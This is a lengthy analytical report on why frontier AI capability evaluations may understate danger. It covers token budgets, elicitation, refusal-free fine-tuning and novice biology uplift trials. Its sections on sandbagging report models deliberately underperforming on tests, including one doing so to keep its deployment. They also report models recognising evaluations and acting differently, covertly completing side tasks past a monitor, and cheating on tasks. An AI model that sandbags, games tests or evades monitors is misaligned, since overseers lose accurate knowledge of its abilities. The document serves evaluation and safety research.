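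Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. A company could judge the same model to be well short of a threshold or close to it, depending on how many tokens it allowed in the test.

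With a budget of 50 million tokens, an average run cost only about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Evaluators spend a lot in total because they need to run many tasks several times each, which an attacker with one target does not need to do.

A fixed token budget also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the number of tokens models need for hacking and software engineering tasks with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed the simulated takeover of a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

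The institute summarizes hacking ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure should be treated with some caution, because in May AISI gave the longest task in this test suite as 12 hours, so 14 would be an extrapolation. Progress over the previous year also appeared about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the additional tokens. A company that compares each model with its predecessor at a small budget could miss much of the difference between them.

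More computing power raises scores much more on some tests than on others. When McFadyen and colleagues went beyond the computing budgets that other evaluators typically use, scores rose by about 12 points on both advanced mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, though the mathematics result rests on only 12 problems. Scores on two software tests rose by about one point or less, partly because the usual budgets for those tests were already large. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the gain was 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, as it can with code. If so, limited budgets are a bigger problem for judging whether a model has reached a hacking threshold than for judging its abilities in the parts of biology where feedback comes slowly from a laboratory.

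Evaluators can check whether scores are still rising when the token budget runs out. The result may differ even between versions of one model. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested a newer version on the network takeover, and its average score leveled off before that limit, high but short of full completion.

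If a model's score stops rising with more attempts, that is reassuring only about the setup used in the test. With Meta's original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's score would have levelled off at about half the maximum, and an evaluator could easily have mistaken this for the best the model could do. The same model solved every problem with Naptime.

### Refusals and further training

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the public version may measure its tendency to refuse more than its knowledge. They can avoid this by testing a version trained not to refuse. Such testing is most needed for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify.

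Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers made one version that almost never refused, then trained versions further to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They released none of these versions.

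The effects differed greatly between the two domains. On written questions about creating biological threats, the public version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version beat the experts' score of about 20%. Most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and improving the model's use of web searches. But the model remained below expert level at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

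In hacking, further training made almost no difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, and web access rarely helped. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. Every version failed every simulated network unless the researchers supplied hints. The models mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches, and specialized hacking practice did not fix these problems. None of the team's other methods added more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that someone would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching publicly available code for flaws, but would hesitate to do so on a live system where defenders might notice.

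The strengthened versions generally did no better than o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had judged below its High threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either domain, even after this training.

This is better evidence than a test of the public version could have provided, because the researchers used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match. But it is only one team's effort, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, their tools were basic, and more elaborate scaffolds might have drawn out more capability. They also compared gpt-oss with other companies' open models without giving those models the same training, so the comparison probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its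 rivals than it is. The finding also reflects only the methods of August 2025. If someone later discovers a better method, OpenAI cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### How much elicitation is enough

A common answer is that testers should match the effort of the attackers they are worried about. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in October 2024, testers were to use enough resources to extrapolate to what realistic attackers could do. They were to assume that someone might steal the model or get past its safeguards, test versions without safety training, and consider what scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting would add.

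Anthropic had sometimes failed to meet even a lower standard than this. Looking back on its first year under the policy, it acknowledged that some of its tests left out standard techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The company thought that these might have improved performance slightly and that the omission posed minimal risk. It may have been right about those tests, but Naptime's additions to Meta's benchmark included room to reason and repeated attempts, so it isn't safe to assume that the effect is small.

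In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a negative result is meaningful only if the evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not outdo a national intelligence service, whose abilities are secret. Evaluators can gain an advantage by testing versions of the model that do not refuse requests or by training it for the dangerous task, but attackers can do the same if they steal the model or if its weights are openly released.

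Barnett and Thiergart's larger claim is that tests cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation is as good as it could be. This is true of everything a model might ever do, but a threshold for misuse concerns only what certain people could get the model to do. In principle, a sufficiently thorough team could show that those people would fail. Barnett and Thiergart accept this, though they doubt that current testing is good enough. They are more worried about a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had found or deliberately underperform on the tests.

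The opposite worry is that evaluators use means no real attacker has. OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss on data that a novice would lack the expertise to assemble, and the company ran Astra with up to 64 helper agents. A failure under these conditions is more reassuring, since weaker attackers would presumably fail too. But a success is harder to interpret, because a model that gives good advice on weapons only after a team of specialists has spent months training it might not help a science graduate working alone.

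But an attacker can rely on other people's work, since one skilled person can publish a scaffold or a modified open model for thousands of others to use. AISI points out that abilities too expensive for most people today may become affordable as token prices fall. A result that overstates the present danger may therefore describe next year's fairly well, which matters a great deal if the developer cannot withdraw the model.

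Irregular has proposed making the comparison with attackers concrete by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If a run costs $10 and succeeds 2% of the time, each success costs about $500. Almost any criminal could afford that, so someone who objects that the testers used an unrealistic number of attempts would have to explain why an attacker wouldn't pay it. At $1 million per success, most individuals couldn't afford the attack, but a government could. The figure covers only computing costs, not the expertise needed to build the scaffold or the risk of getting caught.

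McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a wide range of budgets and stating the prompts, feedback and number of attempts. Results at low budgets would then indicate what an ordinary user could do, and results at high budgets what a well-funded group could do. This would let people with different attackers in mind argue from the same evidence, though it would not settle which attacker a threshold should be about or how much margin to leave for untried methods.

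### Old and weak tests in academic research

Policymakers also draw on academic studies, which often test models under worse conditions than the companies do. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. They measured how far the models in these papers were behind the best model available at the time of testing, using a capability index on which GPT-5 scores 150.

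The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about nine months later, are 7.9 points apart. The gap was growing by about four points a year. Most papers do not state when the tests took place, so the researchers usually had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Authors who report dates may also be more careful about using current models, so neither figure is necessarily right for the whole literature.

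Weak elicitation is harder to measure because many papers leave out the details. Of the full-text papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21% reported whether it was switched on. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested. A study of a small, outdated model with no tools can therefore lead to a headline about what AI cannot do, and that claim can then end up in a policy document.

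Gringras and Salahshoor caution that a study can test a model well behind the best one and still reach the right conclusion. They did not rerun any of the studies, and a current model with good tools might fail some of the same tasks. But anyone who cites such a paper as evidence that a model is below a dangerous threshold should first check which model the authors tested and how hard they tried to make it succeed.

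## Checking whether the model is holding back

A model may score badly because testers gave it a poor prompt or too few tools, or because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The score alone doesn't show which happened. A model that gets 30% on a virology test might have reached 80% with a search engine, or it might have known most of the answers and deliberately given wrong ones.

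Better tools and more attempts can fix poor elicitation, but a sandbagging model can still deliberately fail. For instance, about 150 failures in a row rule out a 2% success rate only if the model was trying each time.

A model can sandbag without having plans of its own. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer could deliberately train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests. It could also happen by accident, if a developer trains a model to stop refusing and the model learns to give poor answers instead. Companies often run their biology tests on versions trained not to refuse, so such an accident would affect the results they rely on most.

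### How often models recognize tests

A model that holds back only on tests has to tell them apart from ordinary use. Researchers call this "evaluation awareness". It appears in some models' written reasoning, but in others only in their internal activity, which researchers try to decode with interpretability tools.

The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the latest figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behavior, the model internally treated the situation as a test, and this influenced a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures exclude cases in which a model recognized the test but acted no differently, so the models may recognize a larger share of tests. The audit checks for misconduct such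 as deception, and the rate may be different on biology or hacking tests.

Other measures give very different numbers. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that at the start of one phase of training, the model mentioned a grader in most of its long coding tasks, though the prompts had not mentioned one. In training meant to improve its conduct, the rate was about 5%. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that two measures of that model's awareness moved in opposite directions.

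Written reasoning can also lag behind internal activity. In one simulated conversation, Mythos 5.1 spent months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. Its decoded activity repeatedly described the exchange as a graded exercise long before the model briefly considered, in its written reasoning, whether the scenario was a roleplay.

Awareness of being tested does not always lower a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search test and decrypted the test's answers.

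There is some evidence that awareness of being tested makes models behave better. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert misbehavior increased when his team removed remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks. The blogger peralice (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when it was told that a task was part of a benchmark measuring its behavior. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

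Neither experiment measured dangerous abilities. But if a model treats a question about pathogens as a test of its conduct, it might deliberately give a weak answer for the same reason that it cheats less. As cheema complains, Anthropic does not say how much awareness changed the model's choices or in which direction, so its figures cannot show whether this happens.

### Models built to hide an ability

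Researchers can't tell whether a method uncovers hidden ability unless they know what the model can really do. They therefore build models with a known hidden ability, usually by training a capable model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The score with the password shows the model's true ability, and the score without it is what an evaluator would normally see. Researchers then test the method without the password and measure how much of the gap between the two scores it closes. If a model scores 20% without the password and 80% with it, a method that raises the score to 65% has closed three-quarters of the gap.

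Taylor and colleagues built one such model by training a large model to imitate a much smaller one unless it was given a password. They asked it how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones. It correctly answered 11 with the password and answered 8 without it, while the small model answered 6. Someone reading the locked model's reasoning would see what looks like an ordinary counting mistake.

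Researchers disagree about whether an evaluator can recover a model's hidden ability by editing its internal activity, without retraining it. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) tested prompting, further training and activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity as it runs. Steering failed to recover hidden ability on either multiple-choice questions or coding tasks. Prompting and further training both worked on the multiple-choice questions, but only further training worked on the coding tasks.

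Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) argue in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that the problem was the kind of steering. They record part of a model's internal activity while the model answers honestly, then set that part to the recorded values while the model is holding back. They tested this method on eleven password-locked models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the method recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap, about as much as further training did.

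Their explanation is that the lock works like a switch. In one Qwen model, the value they were editing was −28 when the ability was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until they raised the value to about +31, then it jumped. An edit that stops short of that point has almost no effect, which would explain the earlier failures.

Le and colleagues also tried their method on models that Hofstätter's team released. It recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two versions of Mistral 7B, but only 44% on Gemma 2 9B. On coding tasks, it recovered at least 92% on three models specialized for programming and 39% on a general one. It failed on models with an extra defense that keeps disrupting their internal activity as they work. The claim that steering cannot recover hidden ability is therefore wrong for simple locks, though further training has worked on a wider range of tasks.

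An evaluator would also struggle to obtain the recording of honest answers. Le and colleagues had the password, and without it they recovered only about 28% of the gap. Recordings made on school science questions helped elicit knowledge of hazardous biology, but recordings from a model told to sandbag did not help with a model trained to sandbag.

These results may not carry over to a model that hides an ability by its own choice. A password lock is a single behavior that researchers added with brief training, and it may be unusually easy to reverse. A model with its own reasons for holding back might do so differently from task to task, or adapt when testers try something new. It might also be easier to catch if it reasons openly about its plan.

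Le and colleagues came somewhat closer to this case by rewarding a model for wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. The model was right 85% of the time without such a hint and 4% of the time with one. Their method recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but it failed in three of four training runs with a variant of the model that wrote free-form answers. They have not tested the method on sandbagging that arose naturally.

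### An exercise in catching sandbaggers

Recovering an ability is easier when researchers already know that the model has it. The UK AI Security Institute, with the research group FAR.AI and a researcher from Anthropic, ran an exercise in which the auditors did not know which models were hiding abilities. Taylor and colleagues report that one team prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers, and gave some of the models odd habits to mislead the auditors. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, then another 80 hours in which it could also train the models.

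The table shows how confident the auditors were that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

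The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They initially wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". A weak model can easily pass for a sandbagger, as Yew did because it scored poorly for its apparent size.

Detectors based on internal activity did better than transcript reading and correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers. But double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites other work in which such detectors worked better on some models than others and generalized poorly to new kinds of deception.

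Training worked much better. Training on a single correct answer from the test in question restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. The auditors missed Oak in the second phase because they ran out of time to try this on the hacking tasks. Training on other tests did not reliably help, nor did training the models not to refuse. A company therefore cannot rule out sandbagging just by testing a version that never refuses.

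The demonstrations sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a higher score after a demonstration does not prove that a model was holding back. This is a serious problem for someone trying to establish the model's motives, but a much smaller one for someone judging whether it has the capability, since an attacker could give it the same demonstration.

The exercise does not provide a general detection rate, because it involved only one team of auditors and both sandbaggers came from the same base model. The sandbaggers may also have been unusually hard to catch, because their makers had trained them directly to underperform and they did not need to plan it in their written reasoning.

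### Is real sandbagging rare or crude?

Skeptics can fairly reply that nobody has shown a frontier model deliberately underperforming (sandbagging) to stay below a danger threshold. In September, Anthropic had a grader model check 500 transcripts from Mythos 5.1's biology and chemistry tests and 300 from its hacking tests. None scored above 1 out of 10 for signs of sandbagging. Anthropic also found no cases when it monitored internal use of the model.

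Known examples of sandbagging can also be easy to detect. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that the small model Llama-3-8B, when told to sandbag on a multiple-choice test, answered E or F 58% of the time. An evaluator could notice this pattern without knowing any of the correct answers. The paper cautions that a more sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers.

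The blog post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a real case of sandbagging by a frontier model. In Apollo's tests, Meta's Muse Spark sandbagged to avoid losing its deployment. The model mentioned Apollo by name in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". The sandbagging was easy to catch because the model was so open about it.

The main dispute is whether models will keep revealing when they intend to sandbag. Anthropic checked 1,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 for signs of sandbagging. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company thought a sandbagging model might sometimes hide its intention but would probably reveal it at least once. He objects that this could stop being true just when the danger becomes serious.

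Some evidence supports his view. When Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to complete harmful side tasks in secret, it succeeded without alerting a monitor in 16% to 17% of attempts, even though the monitor could read its reasoning. Turning off extended reasoning made almost no difference. This shows that the model can act covertly without first writing out a plan, but not that it would do so without being told to.

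How much the clean audit shows also depends on how often the grader catches sandbagging. If it caught every case, 500 clean biology and chemistry transcripts would rule out a sandbagging rate above about 0.6% by the usual 5% standard. If it caught one case in ten, they would rule out only rates above about 6%. Anthropic does not give a detection rate, and the British auditors' experience with Cedar suggests that the rate could be low for a model that imitates honest mistakes.

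### What would rule it out

The most useful evidence would come from training the model on a few correct solutions to the dangerous-capability test and then measuring it again on new questions, which Taylor and colleagues recommend as a short-term remedy. If the score barely moves, sandbagging is a less likely explanation for the low result. But an unchanged score is not conclusive, because further training also failed on the models that Le and colleagues built with an extra defense. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that developers can train some models to keep their abilities hidden during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, but training on example solutions quickly restored those abilities. Evaluators also need correct solutions to train on. The British auditors got theirs from a stronger model, which a company testing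 the world's strongest model cannot do.

Evaluators could also measure how well they detect sandbagging. They could lock an ability in some copies of the model being assessed, mix these with unaltered copies, and ask auditors to identify the locked ones. If the auditors found nine in ten of them and raised few false alarms, then finding nothing in the original model would be meaningful evidence that it wasn't sandbagging, at least in the ways they had practiced detecting.

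To check whether a model holds back only when it recognizes a test, evaluators could run the same tasks with and without signs of an evaluation. A large difference in scores would be direct evidence of a problem. Equal scores would be reassuring only if the model had mistaken one version for real use, which is becoming harder to arrange. The comparison would also miss a model that hides an ability from everyone. Such a model gives attackers no help at first, but if its weights leak, someone could recover the ability with further training.

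## Connecting test scores to real harm: novices and known biological weapons

A model can answer questions about growing viruses better than most virologists even if a novice who follows its advice still kills every batch of cells. The lower biology thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic concern what a novice could do with a model's help, but companies mostly measure the model's own performance. They have to infer the novice's abilities from those results, and cheaper tests require more assumptions.

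| Evidence | What a good result shows | What else must be true before it means danger |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model knows relevant facts | Missing facts are what stop novices, and novices know what to ask |
| Laboratory troubleshooting questions | The model can diagnose a problem that an expert has described | A novice would notice the problem, describe it properly and spot a wrong answer |
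| Written planning trials | People write better plans with the model than without it | Graders can tell a workable plan from a plausible one, and someone could carry it out |
| Hands-on laboratory trials | Novices get further in a laboratory with the model | They could also obtain materials and equipment and join the separate steps together |

Even a novice who could do all the laboratory work would still have to want mass casualties, persist for months, avoid detection and spread the agent effectively. No experiment covers these further requirements. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models them and the earlier stages with six parameters, which at least lets people see where they disagree.

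A low score early in the chain is more informative than a high one. A model that knows less virology than a student is unlikely to guide anyone through a difficult procedure, so companies could once rule out danger with inexpensive sets of questions. That method no longer works now that models outperform experts on most of these question sets (METR, 2026). A high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, but it removes a reason to think the model is safe, and the company then needs evidence from further along the chain.

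### Questions that models answer better than experts

The best-known troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, which 57 expert virologists helped develop, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. METR reports that OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. Claude models went from below the experts to comfortably above them within a year, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Using other questions, government testers at UK AISI also found that the best models beat the expert baseline, by up to 60% on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology and by up to 90% on troubleshooting laboratory experiments (*Frontier AI Trends Report*).

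These tests leave out the user. For the test, an expert has already noticed what went wrong and described it in the right terms, which is a large part of solving the problem. A beginner looking at a cloudy flask may not know that the cloudiness matters.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* tested novices, but only on tasks done at a computer. Novices who answered the questions with help from several models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. They still did worse than the models working alone. Some novices must therefore have rejected correct answers or failed to get them from the models, even though they didn't have to write the questions themselves.

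### Written plans

In a planning trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reports that participants with Claude 4 models, and Opus 4 in particular, scored much higher than the internet group and made substantially fewer critical errors. Results like these were among the reasons the company tightened safeguards for Opus 4. A similar experiment in 2023, with the models of that time, had found no significant difference.

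The trial tests the threshold more closely than a quiz does, because it involves real people and a sensible comparison. But a plan with two critical errors is not twice as dangerous as one with four, since a single error may be enough to make it fail. Graders can also miss mistakes that only show up in the lab. Anthropic itself calls such trials imperfect proxies, because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

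The UK institute tested in a laboratory whether written protocols were feasible. Non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This test avoids relying on graders' impressions, but it doesn't show how many of those non-experts could have followed their own protocols.

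The choice of comparison matters as much here as it did in wording the thresholds. In November 2026 the developer Reflection compared novices using its new model, Beam, with novices using a rival model, Kimi K3. Graders looked for 14 elements that a plan for reconstructing a virus would need to succeed in a laboratory. The Beam group had a lower top score and fewer submissions that scored above zero, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)*. This is some evidence, from a small sample, that releasing Beam would not make matters worse than Kimi K3 already had. But it is no evidence that Beam is below a danger threshold, because the same result could occur whether both models were harmless or both were dangerous.

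### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Until 2026, public evidence from real laboratories came from tiny pilots. Anthropic ran one in 2024 with eight people and basic procedures. It found no benefit from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, leaving little room for improvement. Another pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)*, had Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience attempt a routine genetic engineering exercise. It was also too small to support firm conclusions.

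*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone first received four hours of training in using such models.

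The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions, between June and August 2025, to complete five tasks that stand in for the stages of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless, and the tasks were deliberately unconnected so that nobody could combine them into something dangerous. The researchers supplied goals but no instructions, and participants had to work out what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

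The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five of the 76 people with the internet alone completed all three (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with models (5.2%).

The secondary results, however, suggest that the models helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favor would arise by chance about 6% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% cutoff. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a gap that met the 5% standard. This comparison deserves less weight because leaving out dropouts can undo the balance that random assignment created.

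When the researchers split the tasks into smaller steps, the model group was ahead on 21 of 22. These 21 results are far from independent, because only people who get past an early step can reach the later ones. After the trial, the researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, calls this pattern a positive trend.

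### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

The model group completed the core tasks 0.79 times as often as the internet group, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This range is too wide to justify a headline saying that AI did not help. The data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chances of success by about three-quarters and with models making success more than two and a half times as likely.

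The range is wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and 75 people per group would have been plenty to detect a gap of that size. The tasks were much harder than pilot runs had suggested.

Suppose that models really raise the completion rate from 5% to 15%. In a trial of this size, about 4 people in the internet group and 11 or 12 in the model group would finish. Under the statistical test that Hong and colleagues used, a difference of 4 to 12 is significant, but 4 to 11 is not, so the trial would detect this tripling only a little more than half the time. Starting from the completion rate they observed, the researchers calculated that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

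The trial is still strong evidence against a large effect from the models of mid-2025. If they had raised the completion rate to 40%, about 31 people in the model group would have finished instead of four. The trial provides only weak evidence about smaller effects.

A result consistent with a 2.6-fold increase does not meet a rule-out standard unless the company is willing to say that such an increase would not be meaningful.

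### Missing skill or bad advice?

Many people took the result to confirm that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and struggle to put into words. If so, better chatbots would change little. Several observations fit this reading. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

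The cell-growing results fit poorly with the idea that novices fail because they lack hands-on training. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. The failures were concentrated in assembling DNA and producing the virus, and assembling DNA starts with choices made at a computer.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organization RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and chat records to see where those choices went wrong. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had requested the right pieces of DNA, but only 12 of them (about 21%) went on to assemble the finished product correctly, which looked like a failure of manual skill.

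But many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong pieces, and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 worked with the correct pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Only those 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. The models had often given participants bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues say 2026 models no longer make those mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

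The 41% may somewhat overstate what novices can do, because those who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able than the rest. They might not be typical of people whom a better model had steered to the right choice. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the inference that novices failed because they lack the manual skill. Part of the barrier was the quality of the models, which have since improved.

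Others doubt that the skill barrier was ever very high. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from their own and their SecureBio colleagues' laboratory experience that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They think models can put into words much of what such a project needs. The case shows that a determined amateur can teach himself dangerous technical work. But it is a single case, chosen because it succeeded, and the materials were not alive, so it is weak evidence of what fraction of amateurs would manage the same in biology, which is what a randomized trial measures.

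The trial differed from a real attack in ways that could bias its result in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, and they never had to combine the steps into one project. A real attacker would have to arrange all of that in secret. But participants also could not study at home, ask another person for help or continue past eight weeks, and 40% of the model group never showed a model a photograph of their work. A motivated attacker with a year to spend might learn to use the models better. METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect.

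Other evidence points more clearly toward danger. Transformer quotes the UK institute as finding, in internal studies, that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM." That matters if it holds up, but measuring how much the model contributed would require a success rate for comparable people who lacked one. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 55% of novices grew cells successfully without a model.

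### Results that arrive after the models have moved on

Participants in the large trial finished work on August 22, 2025, and the results came out on February 18, 2026. Participants had access to GPT-5 for about the last two weeks of the trial and to Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last four days. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Nine months later, Rodriguez and colleagues still described hands-on trials of newer models as future work, and Reflection described its own as early-stage.

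METR reports that a team of four took more than a year to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants, which explains the delay. A company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Money was a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Adding one more model to a trial already running costs little.

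METR proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year and using them to interpret the results of the quick tests. If novices gained little from a model with a certain score, a company could be fairly relaxed about the next model with the same score. But this works only while the quick tests still distinguish between models. When the old model and its successor both score near the top, the old trial has little bearing on the successor.

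The proposal also depends on the company being able to restrict a model after releasing it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if the results of a trial are worrying, and may find a few months of elevated risk tolerable. It can't tighten the safeguards on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. METR recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them, since good ones take months to develop.

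### Do company reports say what would count as danger?

If trials come too late for most release decisions, companies have to rely on tests and explain what the results mean. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies were not explaining this. He objected less to the scores than to the lack of reasoning connecting them to the companies' conclusions.

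OpenAI published four biology tests for o3. It described one as close to saturation, and o3 matched or beat the experts on the other three. OpenAI nonetheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, without explaining how it reached that conclusion or which result would have changed it. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet reliably take people through the key bottlenecks, citing scores on six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold but that Opus 4 might not be, and repeatedly noted that Sonnet was the weaker model. Stein-Perlman objected that a model weaker than a dangerous one can still be dangerous.

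One reader replied that the companies' high bars might be reasonable, because short tests measure little of what makes a model useful in a long project. The laboratory trial later gave this argument some support, since participants who could use both o3 and Opus 4 completed the core tasks no more often than the internet group. In hindsight, OpenAI's relaxed conclusion about o3 therefore looks better than the reasoning it published. But outsiders reading the report in 2025 could not tell whether the judgment was sound or lucky, and the next one may be wrong.

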